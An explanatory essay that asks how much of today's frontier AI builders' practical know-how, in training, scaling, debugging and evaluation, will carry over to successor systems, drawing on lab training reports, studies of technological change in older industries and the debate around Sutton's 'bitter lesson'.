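# Whether frontier AI builders' knowledge will carry over to successor systems

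## What frontier builders know, and what a successor system is

Frontier builders are the researchers and engineers who design, train and test the most capable AI models. Nearly all of their experience is with transformers, a neural network design from 2017, trained at very large scale. The systems that replace today's may differ from these in several ways, and nobody yet knows how much of the builders' knowledge will still apply. This matters because governments, investors and journalists routinely ask builders what future AI will be like.

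Suppose someone asks an engineer who has trained several leading models how a leading system will behave five years from now. The engineer has seen expensive training runs fail, has a good sense of which published results to ignore, and can often tell from a graph that something is wrong. Some of this knowledge may apply to the future system, even though it does not exist yet and the engineer has no experience with it. To work out which part, we need to look at how builders make a model, what they learn by doing it, and what might change.

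### How builders make a current model

The leading companies publish little about their methods. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives a fuller account in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which accompanies its release of six open models with their data, code and training logs. These models are not the strongest, but they were developed in the same stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes for general-purpose AI.

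Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units act on one another. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion parameters, but a routing mechanism selects only about 24 billion for any one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

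Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The weights start as random numbers. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of about 0.7 therefore means that the model gave the right token a probability of one half, on a geometric average. An algorithm works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats. K2-Horizon's flagship went through 450,000 such steps of about 34 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion in all. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant.

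The K2 Team then continued the same next-token training on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, extending the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 to about 512,000 tokens. Post-training for the flagship then relied mainly on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team trained five specialist models this way, for search, tool use and other domains, merged their weights into one model, and used demonstrations to address the remaining weaknesses. Many developers also use RL to create reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

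Once the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing. A conversation changes the text the model processes but not its weights. Developers do update models by training them further or connecting them to databases of recent facts, but the model does not keep learning from its own work as an employee would.

### Five kinds of know-how

Know-how is practical knowledge of how to make something work, and builders leave much of theirs unwritten. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how the company trained its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, is a partial exception. The main pretraining run took 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). Experiments and debugging took another 161,280, and most of that work would not appear in an ordinary research paper. Tunstall, a co-author of the playbook, also complains in the lecture *The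 Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that published research omits most of the decisions that mattered.

For predicting what will carry over, it helps more to divide builders' knowledge by subject than by who holds it. Raffel's *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* sorts builders by the work they do, and caricatures each camp as believing that its own work matters most. Divided by subject, most of the knowledge falls into five kinds, and few people are strong in all five.

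Know-how about parts means knowing which components suit which model and what tends to go wrong with them. One such component is the optimizer, the algorithm that turns information about errors into changes in the weights. AdamW, the long-standing default, rescales the change for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a whole table of weights as one object and evens out the change so that no single direction dominates. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, describes a shift from AdamW to Muon since 2025. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, which has no connection with the K2 Team, found that Muon was efficient but unstable. It added a safeguard, and in *Kimi K2* (2025) it reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. The K2 Team stayed with AdamW in 2026.

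Systems know-how means knowing how to keep thousands of chips working correctly on one calculation. It includes numerical precision: the K2 Team stored the flagship's master weights as 32-bit numbers but did most of the arithmetic in a faster 16-bit format. It also includes a lot of debugging. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 for about a trillion tokens while the loss fell smoothly. Then the engineers noticed that it was scoring worse than their older model, SmolLM2, had at the same stage, although SmolLM2 was little more than half the size. SmolLM3 was too big for one chip, so each layer was split across two. Both chips had drawn their random starting weights from the same seed, so the two halves started out correlated. The fix took a couple of lines of code, and the team restarted the run from the beginning.

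Some of this knowledge is closer to intuition about the system. When the loss of K2-Horizon's flagship model jumped, the usual response was to resume from the last saved checkpoint. Around step 200,520, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past the problem only after a rollback to a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. The K2 Team deliberately left the monitoring software without a rule for such cases, so that an engineer would decide how far back to go.

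Scaling know-how lets builders predict a large run from small ones, which matters because nobody can afford to practise at full size. One quantity they must choose in advance is the learning rate, the size of each nudge to the weights. In small experiments the K2 Team found that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of model size:

best learning rate ∝ 1 / √N

where N is the number of active parameters. The flagship has about 27 times as many active parameters as the smallest model in the family, so the rule calls for a rate about 5.2 times lower. The team used one 5.7 times lower. Hugging Face adds a rule of thumb about which small-scale findings to trust. A change that hurts a small model will almost certainly hurt a large one, so builders can drop it. A change that helps a small model still needs a longer test.

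Another part of builders' knowledge is testing, or knowing what a score does and does not show. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because encyclopaedia prose is easier to predict, so the lower loss does not mean the model is more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger version of this problem, the "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in real use. One cause is that test questions have leaked into the training data.

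Know-how about behaviour concerns how trained models act and what training does to them. The K2 Team learned that extensive training on long tasks makes small models prone to repeating themselves in endless loops. It collected examples of its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models looping and used them in a short extra stage of training to discourage the looping. The smallest model needed different treatment because the mathematics RL recipe made its outputs lose too much variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding. These models came from the same family, team and year, so their differences call for a little caution in assuming that know-how will carry over to less similar systems.

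### Four ways a successor could differ

A successor system is a future leading AI system that differs from today's in one or more of four ways: its architecture, its training method, whether it learns after release, and who or what designed it. A system that differs in only one of these ways would be much easier for an engineer to deal with than one that differs in all four.

The smallest change from current practice is to use far more reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining took most of the computation for K2-Horizon's flagship, and its RL stage lasted under five days. A successor could reverse those proportions and learn most of its abilities by trial and error rather than by predicting existing text.

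Continual learning would be a sharper break. A system would retain what it learns from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities. Today a developer can release a model knowing that every user has the same weights it tested. With continual learning, the system in use would gradually come to differ from the one tested, perhaps in different ways for each user.

A new architecture would change the network itself, though the line between a refinement and a new design is blurry. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* how structurally similar leading open models remain to GPT-2, from 2019. But the 93 models in his *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* include hybrids that combine attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating each token to others, with layers of a different kind. Moonshot AI changed both the attention and the connections between layers in Kimi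 K3. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, a figure that also includes the effect of better data and other improvements.

The last possibility is that AI systems design the successor. In automated AI research, AI systems propose, run and judge the experiments, with people supervising to varying degrees. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are already synthetic, meaning that programs generated them, but people still chose the training recipe. If AI systems made most of those choices too, the resulting model might still be an ordinary transformer, but its human builders might know much less about it because they would not have run the failed experiments that led to it.

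### The test for carry-over

Knowledge carries over if it still gives correct predictions or good decisions when someone applies it to a different kind of system. Nobody can check this directly for a system that does not exist, but one can ask what regularity the knowledge relies on and whether the successor would keep that regularity.

When a Hacker News reader asked how long the Hugging Face playbook would stay current, its co-author Lewis Tunstall (posting as lewtun) replied that he expected it to remain relevant for as long as the transformer does. This is a sensible first approximation, but it is too coarse for many purposes. Some of the playbook's advice, such as changing one thing at a time in an experiment, would easily outlive the transformer, while other knowledge can stop applying even if the transformer remains in use.

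Loss spikes, the sudden jumps described above, are one case of such failure. In the K2 Team's previous model, K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training, and an engineer who had worked on it might have expected the same of the next model. But in the closest K2-Horizon counterpart, a transformer of much the same design, only 52 per cent of spikes came that early. The K2 Team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference, since it fell steadily during K2-V2's training but stayed at its peak for most of K2-Horizon's. One K2-Horizon model did use a falling rate, and 91 per cent of its spikes came early. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because this model was also the smallest and trained on far less data. If the team is right, the K2-V2 pattern applies to training with a falling learning rate, not to transformers in general.

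Knowledge can also carry over in part. The program that monitored the flagship's loss followed the design of the one for K2-V2. It triggered a rollback when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once. Those thresholds suit the range of losses in one particular run, and the K2 Team warns that engineers must reset them if the range changes. The procedure carried over to the next project, but the settings had to be found again. An engineer's experience probably includes a lot of both kinds of knowledge, and it may not be obvious to the engineer which parts will carry over.

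Builders may even keep a practice after the original reason for it no longer applies. Weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step, was originally meant to stop the network from memorising its training data. Modern models see so much more data than they have weights that memorising is unlikely to be the main worry, and Apte argues that weight decay now helps mostly by keeping training stable. If so, there is less reason to apply the same decay throughout training, so Apte reduced it as the learning rate fell. The largest model tested reached the same loss in about 30 per cent fewer steps. It had under a billion parameters, so the gain may not hold at the frontier. Still, builders who knew only that weight decay works would have had no reason to look for this gain.

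The test is hard to apply because people often learn what their knowledge relied on only when it fails. Hugging Face had checked every change of architecture and data between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3. It had not checked the splitting of layers across chips, because its small experiments had also used splitting and the results had looked reasonable. SmolLM2 had fitted on a single chip, so splitting could not have correlated its starting weights, and nobody had thought to list uncorrelated starting weights as a condition of the recipe.

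## How new technology preserves or destroys know-how

Economists and management scholars have studied what happened to engineers' knowledge during similar changes in older industries. Much of that work builds on a 1986 paper by Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who sorted large technical advances by their effect on the skills of established firms. They called an advance competence-enhancing if it builds on existing know-how, so that old skills keep their value, and competence-destroying if developing and making the product requires new skills and knowledge.

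*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) quotes these definitions and gives the electronic calculator as an example of a competence-destroying technology. The makers of electromechanical calculators lost the value of their engineering knowledge. They also lost the value of their repair services, because the electronic machines did not need servicing and general office retailers could sell them. By contrast, Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, cement and minicomputers and found no competence-destroying advance in airlines, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*.

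A firm's survival is a separate question from whether its knowledge stays useful. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which had a strong reputation for quality and service in hospital equipment. Rothaermel and Hill tested the importance of such assets on 26 years of data from four industries. Their results broadly support the idea that established firms do well after a competence-destroying change if newcomers need something only those firms have, and badly if newcomers can buy what they need on the open market. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer drug research, adds that established firms can keep up even in research if they gain access to the new capabilities. A leading AI company with money, chips and customers might therefore survive a change that made most of its engineers' experience useless, so its survival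 would be poor evidence that the experience had carried over.

### When the parts stay the same and the links change

Tushman and Anderson distinguish changes that preserve know-how from changes that ruin it. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, point out that one change can do both. They separate knowledge of a product's parts (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts work together (architectural knowledge).

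Henderson and Clark's simplest example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental improvement, and everything the company knows still applies. Central air conditioning uses compressors and refrigerants, and the company can see at once that it must learn a new trade. A portable fan is harder to judge. Its blade, motor and control system are all familiar, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and the weight of the housing may start to affect how well the blade works. Henderson and Clark call this an architectural innovation. They argue that established firms handle such changes badly because the firms think they already understand them.

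Henderson and Clark use "architectural" to describe changes in how a product's parts affect one another, not the design of a neural network. If a company swapped one kind of attention layer for another and changed nothing else, the network would have a new neural architecture, but Henderson and Clark would call the change a modular innovation, like putting a digital dialling device into an analogue telephone. If a company instead kept the same network design but did most of its training by reinforcement learning, the data, the scoring programs and the chips would affect one another in new ways. That is much closer to what Henderson and Clark mean by an architectural innovation.

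Henderson and Clark's evidence comes from photolithographic aligners, machines that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by positioning a patterned mask over the wafer and shining light through it. They collected costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technologies hardly changed, yet the industry went through four architectural changes, and each time the leading firm lost its lead. Perkin-Elmer took 78 per cent of sales in one generation of machines, 10 per cent in the next and under 1 per cent in the one after that. GCA, which had displaced it, fell from 55 per cent to 12, although the newest machines were still early in their commercial life when the data ended.

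By 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. Contact could damage the mask, so the next design, the proximity aligner, held it slightly above the wafer. Kasper's contact aligners already had a mechanism for separating the mask and wafer while lining them up, but its accuracy had barely mattered. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism had to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and exactly parallel to the wafer, during exposure. Kasper modified the old mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed processing errors, which it believed had been the main problem with contact aligners. When Canon introduced a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was a copy of a Kasper machine. The team had judged it by the criteria for a good contact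 aligner and had not considered the redesigned gap mechanism worth checking.

Perkin-Elmer's failure matters more for anyone who wants forecasts from builders. Its engineers accurately predicted how individual components would improve in both the old and the new kind of machine, but they missed how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would work together to give the new machine a decisive advantage.

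Henderson and Clark explain this by arguing that engineers stop revisiting the basic choices once an industry settles on a design. The engineers' knowledge of the links between components turns into routines for who talks to whom, which information to ignore, and what to try first when something breaks. GCA had organised its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for understanding how components interacted. In the 1970s a carmaker designed a bonnet in a new, thinner steel using methods that had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody quite knew why. The new bonnet shook with the engine. Hugging Face's trouble with correlated starting weights was similar because it came from how two routine operations interacted.

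These cases are limited evidence. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect they were interested in, so their study cannot show how often experienced firms fail. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and several rapid changes of top management. AcaWiki's summary of Henderson's later study of the same industry, *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, reports that established firms invested heavily in new technologies but were less successful at exploiting them. Still, the cases count against the assumption that people who know every part of a system will notice when the system has changed. Of the five kinds of know-how, only knowledge of parts is plainly component knowledge. Much of the rest concerns links, so a change that looks small on a diagram could make more of builders' know-how obsolete than they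 expect.

### Why an expert might refuse to switch

Kasper misread the change it faced, but experienced people may also understand a new technology and still decide to stay with the old one. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) gives a mathematical model in which this can happen. In the model, practice makes a user more productive, but only up to a limit that depends on the technology. To go beyond that limit, the user must switch to a better technology and lose some expertise.

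Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, restate the model. In each period the user picks a setting z and tries to match a target y:

output = γⁿ [1 − (y − z)²]

Here n is the grade of the technology, and γ, which is greater than 1, is the factor by which each grade improves on the one before. For an AI builder, z might be the learning rate and y the best learning rate for that particular run. The target is a fixed number θₙ, which the user does not know, plus random noise with variance σ_w². Each period's output reveals that period's y, so practice gradually narrows down θₙ. If x is the variance of the user's belief about θₙ, the best available choice of z gives

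expected output = γⁿ (1 − x − σ_w²)

Expertise in this model is simply a low x. When the user moves up a grade, the fixed part of the target changes:

θₙ₊₁ = √α θₙ + ε

α sets how closely the new target depends on the old one, and ε is a new unknown with variance σ_ε². The user's uncertainty after the switch is αx + σ_ε². Practice on the old technology can reduce αx but not σ_ε².

Suppose that γ = 1.5, α = 0.5, σ_ε² = 0.25 and σ_w² = 0.3, and that the old technology has grade 0. An expert and a novice then face these choices:

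| | Uncertainty now | Expected output if staying | Uncertainty after switching | Expected output if switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Novice | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

The new technology is 50 per cent better, but the expert would produce slightly less with it at first, so an expert who cares only about the current period refuses to switch. The novice switches, having little expertise to lose. One period of practice cuts the novice's uncertainty from 0.45 to 0.18, and a second switch, to grade 2, then gives an expected output of 0.81. The expert's expected output is still 0.68 and can never exceed 0.70 with the old technology.

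The refusal depends heavily on the expert being short-sighted. An expert who switched would expect to produce about 0.84 after one period of practice on the new technology. With these numbers, anyone who gave the next period more than about an eighth of the weight of the present one would accept the temporary loss. Karp and Lee prove more generally that novices never overtake experts in this way if users are patient enough. AI companies invest heavily in work with later returns, so deliberate refusal is probably not their main danger, though a team rushing to finish its next release may be more prone to it.

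The order reverses if α is greater than 1/γ and σ_ε² is small enough. Users then switch only once they know the current technology well, so experts switch first. Experience can therefore speed up or delay a move to new technology, depending on how much knowledge carries over, and nobody has measured this for the next kind of AI system. The user in the model knows α and σ_ε² before deciding, whereas Kasper had to guess and assumed that nearly everything it knew would still apply.

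### How fast technical skills lose value

Job advertisements give a rough idea of how quickly employers' skill requirements change. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. In 2019, 47 per cent of those for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or much rarer in 2007, compared with under 20 per cent in fields such as education and law. About 16 per cent of the computing and mathematical advertisements in 2007 had asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, which was once a common requirement.

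Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 per cent more than other graduates early in their careers, and 33 per cent more by age 50. When Deming and Noray separated the job from the degree, they found a steeper drop among people with other degrees who worked in technical jobs, whose advantage fell from nearly 40 per cent to 20 per cent within a decade. The advantage grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside technical jobs. The loss seems to come from working in jobs whose requirements keep changing, rather than from having studied a technical subject.

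Seniority did little to protect technical workers from changing skill requirements. Roughly 41 per cent of advertisements for technical jobs listed new skills, whether the job was entry-level or required twelve years of experience.

All these figures are relative. Technical graduates' pay still rose with age, and most other graduates never quite caught up. Pay is also an indirect measure of knowledge, partly because people change jobs. At 26, 59 per cent of computer science and engineering graduates worked in computing or engineering, but only 41 per cent did at 50, mostly because others had moved into management. Someone can also lose a skill without losing the ability to learn its replacement. Deming and Noray cite a study by Horton and Tambe, which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced that it would no longer support Flash. Programmers' wages did not suffer,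 because they quickly picked up other skills.

### Spread between laboratories

Knowledge can also pass from one laboratory to another while the technology stays much the same, and in AI this seems to happen fast. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a common index, and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. Other major open-weight models were further behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Amazon Ergo at 175.

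A gap of about three months suggests that laboratories quickly copy or rediscover current methods, whether from published papers, from builders who leave to start new laboratories or from their own experiments. But similar scores do not prove similar know-how, because a laboratory can reproduce some of a stronger model's abilities by training on its outputs, without learning how its builders achieved them. Such training may partly explain why the gap is so short. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer.

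None of this is direct evidence about the next technology. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's terms, fast copying lowers x, the uncertainty about today's technology, at more laboratories. It does not change α or σ_ε², so a laboratory that catches up by copying may lose as much of its expertise in the next switch as the laboratory it copied.

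## What the bitter lesson discredits and what it rewards

AI researchers have seen expertise lose its value several times in their own field. The best-known account is an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which use growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls the essay "a bit of biblical text" among people who work on frontier language models. To judge quickly whether an idea is worth pursuing, they ask whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will automatically benefit from extra computation. Sutton, however, now thinks that language models may be the next methods to be beaten in this way.

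### Sutton's argument

Sutton observes that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same. With a fixed amount of computation, almost the only way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the problem, so they add it. According to Sutton, this always helps in the short term, and researchers enjoy seeing a program improve because of something they understand.

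Later, the additions complicate the program and make it harder to improve with more computation. The researchers also become attached to their approach, and progress flattens out. Meanwhile, computation becomes far cheaper, and someone else gets ahead with a simpler method that can use it. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they get: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or experience.

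Chess is Sutton's first example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions. The result dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game.

Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, points out in notes on the essay that Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second but judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature concerned rooks, which are more valuable on a file (a column of the board) with no pawn in the way. If the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus it would get on an unblocked file. Deep Blue's developers considered this rule critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

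DeepMind's AlphaZero, two decades later, was a purer case. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and learned by playing against itself, with no hand-written features. In Go it surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that started from human games. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton attributes that improvement to dropping the human knowledge. His essay describes the same pattern in speech recognition, where statistical models beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, where trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

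Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero supports Sutton but objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. His guess is that Deep Blue would have trounced anything like AlphaZero on the computers of 1997. A little algebra shows why the timing is so uncertain. Suppose each method's error falls as a power of the computation C:

error with expert knowledge = A / Cᵃ

error with a general method = B / Cᵇ

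Expert knowledge makes A smaller than B, so the expert's method leads at first. If b is larger than a, the general method overtakes it once C reaches (B/A)^(1/(b − a)). For example, if B is twice A and the exponents differ by 0.05, the general method needs 20 doublings of computation to catch up, which takes 30 years at one doubling every 18 months. If the exponents differ by 0.1, it needs ten doublings, which take 15 years. In the slower case, an expert could spend a whole career on the expert's method and retire before it was overtaken.

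Nielsen also notes that in some fields, such as factoring large numbers, human mathematical ideas have brought more progress than faster chips. He treats the bitter lesson as a heuristic, which seems right. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

### What the argument leaves standing

Sutton's argument counts against writing human knowledge of chess, grammar or vision into a system, but not against building a system for one purpose. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of protein folding: as computation grows, people need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system still benefits from focusing on proteins.

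Knowledge about methods, by contrast, should become more valuable as computation grows. Somebody has to know which methods keep improving with computation, how to run them on thousands of chips and how to tell whether they are working, and frontier builders know a lot about all this. Sutton does not say in his essay that such knowledge will become more valuable, so this is an inference. The nearest support there is his statement that people should build in only "meta-methods", which then find good approximations to the world for themselves. He came closer in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation.

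Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing which methods scale is very valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with a "retro" version that lacks the improvements made since 2017, and with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. According to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, most of the innovations tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. Together they improved efficiency less than tenfold, under 10 per cent of the total improvement the group extrapolated to 2025. Most of the total came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with computation. A builder who could recognise one of those early would have a large advantage. However, the totals depend on extrapolating well beyond the experiments.

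One weakness of the inference is that scaling know-how may itself be specific to one method. Deep Blue's engineers were experts in large-scale computation, but part of their achievement was a set of custom chess chips that AlphaZero didn't need. Knowledge of learning by self-play stayed useful for longer. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a much earlier backgammon program, with an innovation in search. Much of today's work may be more like the chess chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a never-ending stream of optimizations, each suited to one hardware configuration and model size, that engineers must redo whenever the setup changes.

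Controlled tests of scale against built-in structure are rare. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) criticizes the debate for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations, and finds the best evidence in the physical sciences. In one study there, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) examined networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. If the molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Some network designs guarantee that their predictions follow this rule, while others have to learn it from examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four designs on 34 million molecular samples and measured how the error fell as they added computation.

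Some rules from language models held in these experiments. The error followed a power law, and the best policy was to increase model size and data together, whatever the design. But the designs with more symmetry built in had steeper curves, so their lead grew with scale, whereas many researchers believe that a change of architecture only multiplies the error by a constant. Depth also mattered, although an influential study of transformers had found that it hardly does if a network's total size stays the same. The network without built-in symmetry got worse as it became deeper, while the others improved until they had about 12 to 16 layers. A language-model engineer would have used the right procedure but wrongly predicted some of the results. The models were small enough to train on a single chip, so these findings may change at larger scale.

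The same experiment is a problem for Sutton, who lists symmetries among the things people should not build in. In the algebra above, built-in knowledge helped at first, but the general method eventually overtook it. In this experiment it raised the exponent, so the general method would never catch up. A defender of Sutton can reply that rotational symmetry is exact and easy to write down, unlike the rules of good writing or good chess. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, thinks the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That restriction is reasonable, and the lesson still covers language and most uses of language models.

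### Human design in the network and the data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity but had moved it elsewhere. The celebrated image-recognition networks of the time were convolutional, meaning they looked for the same small patterns at every position in a picture. Their designers had built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more resources. People also put their knowledge into the training procedure and into the training data, by choosing and labeling the examples.

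Sutton had already conceded in his essay that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances. But these are a few assumptions that apply to every image, and they build in much less human knowledge than a catalogue of hand-designed detectors did. Brooks has a stronger argument about data, since builders still put a great deal of work into it.

Brooks also objected that computation takes money and energy, that chip improvement was slowing, and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Nielsen agreed about the slowdown but guessed that computation per dollar might still improve a millionfold or more over the next few decades, and that many organisations would become willing to pay millions of dollars to train a network. Companies now spend far more than that on a single model. The expense has not stopped companies from scaling so far, but it has limited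 how many people can do so at the frontier.

Brooks's objection is more favourable to today's builders than Sutton's essay is. If the ingenuity has moved into networks and training procedures, the people who design them have it. But Brooks also says most machine-learning problems need a human to design a particular network and training regime. If that applied to a successor system, its builders would have to redo much of the design work.

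### Cases near the line

Much of what builders do is more general than a rule about rooks but less general than search. In an undated blog essay, Peike Li suggests that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream", from hand-designed features to architectures, then to training objectives and evaluation, as scale replaces it at each earlier layer. One way to judge where a piece of know-how falls in this range is to ask whether people would have to keep adding to it as models improved.

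The bitter lesson discredits some kinds of prompt and tool design and rewards others. Applications such as the coding tool Cursor select the information a language model receives, arrange many calls to it in sequence and balance performance against cost, according to a note on the site hsu.cy (2025). A prompt that spells out how to analyse a contract contains domain knowledge that a better model may not need. A tool that lets the model run code and see the result is more like search, because the model can use extra computation to try more solutions. Skill in building such tools will probably stay useful longer than skill in writing detailed instructions.

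Hand-made training data is the hardest case. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that the language model Qwen3 performs vastly better than the older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. The essay attributes most of the difference to data closer to the tasks that developers want models to do. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build replicas of popular websites for agents to practise on. The essay compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote experts' rules directly into software. It draws on its author's experience in the field and acknowledges that it lacks detailed evidence. It proposes training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year, with the same computation, to see whether the change in recipe or the change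 in data matters more.

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge Sutton meant. If he meant only the knowledge of the researchers who design the system, then thousands of examples from hired experts do not count, although they serve much the same purpose as hand-written rules. It seems more consistent to count them. On that view, the experts' answers are domain knowledge, while knowing how to measure which data improves a model is a testing skill that could apply to any kind of data.

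A project can depend on people to design the reward without needing them to design the format of the model's reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model trained by RL from a base model, with no human-written reasoning. The model began to lay out its reasoning in labelled steps, check its own work and explore several approaches in parallel. Researchers had previously designed elaborate training pipelines to produce better reasoning, and the paper concludes that scale makes them redundant. In the first stage of RL the model reached 89 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 72 per cent for a 104-billion-parameter model that trained for longer.

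Tang and colleagues still had to design the reward carefully. In a trial with the smaller model, a loose rule about format let it add endless garbled text after its answers. The team switched to a strict rule that gave credit only to responses that ended properly, and kept it for every stage of training. Another trial collapsed within about 800 steps because the software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights gave slightly different probabilities for the same text. Correcting for the mismatch fixed this. Both fixes concern how to run RL and contain no mathematics, so they would be useful to anyone training a similar system on law or medicine, but perhaps not to someone using a very different learning method.

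Attention variants contain little knowledge of language, and builders choose among them largely for the computing resources they use and their performance as models grow, so choosing well is a matter of scaling know-how. There are exceptions. A variant that always gave nearby words the most weight would build in an assumption about language that might hold back a larger model. Another that only saves memory on one type of chip could become pointless when the chip changes.

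### Sutton's case against language models

Many people cite language models as the bitter lesson's greatest success. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that they clearly use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The models improve as developers add more human text, just as earlier approaches improved with added human knowledge before they stalled. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

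In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because internet data let them scale enormously but is finite. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which Sutton considers a big mistake. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with him, asked who would generate this data if all the engineers at the leading companies went on holiday. Javed thinks people still have to decide what good data looks like, so the supply depends on human expertise.

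Patel replies that a language model can be the starting point. It learns from text first, and most of the later computation goes into learning from experience. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and RL complement each other. He compared text to fossil fuels, which will also run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Sutton accepts that researchers could start with human knowledge and scale up afterwards, but he says this has always turned out badly in practice. He thinks this is because people get locked into the knowledge they started with, though he admits that is speculation.

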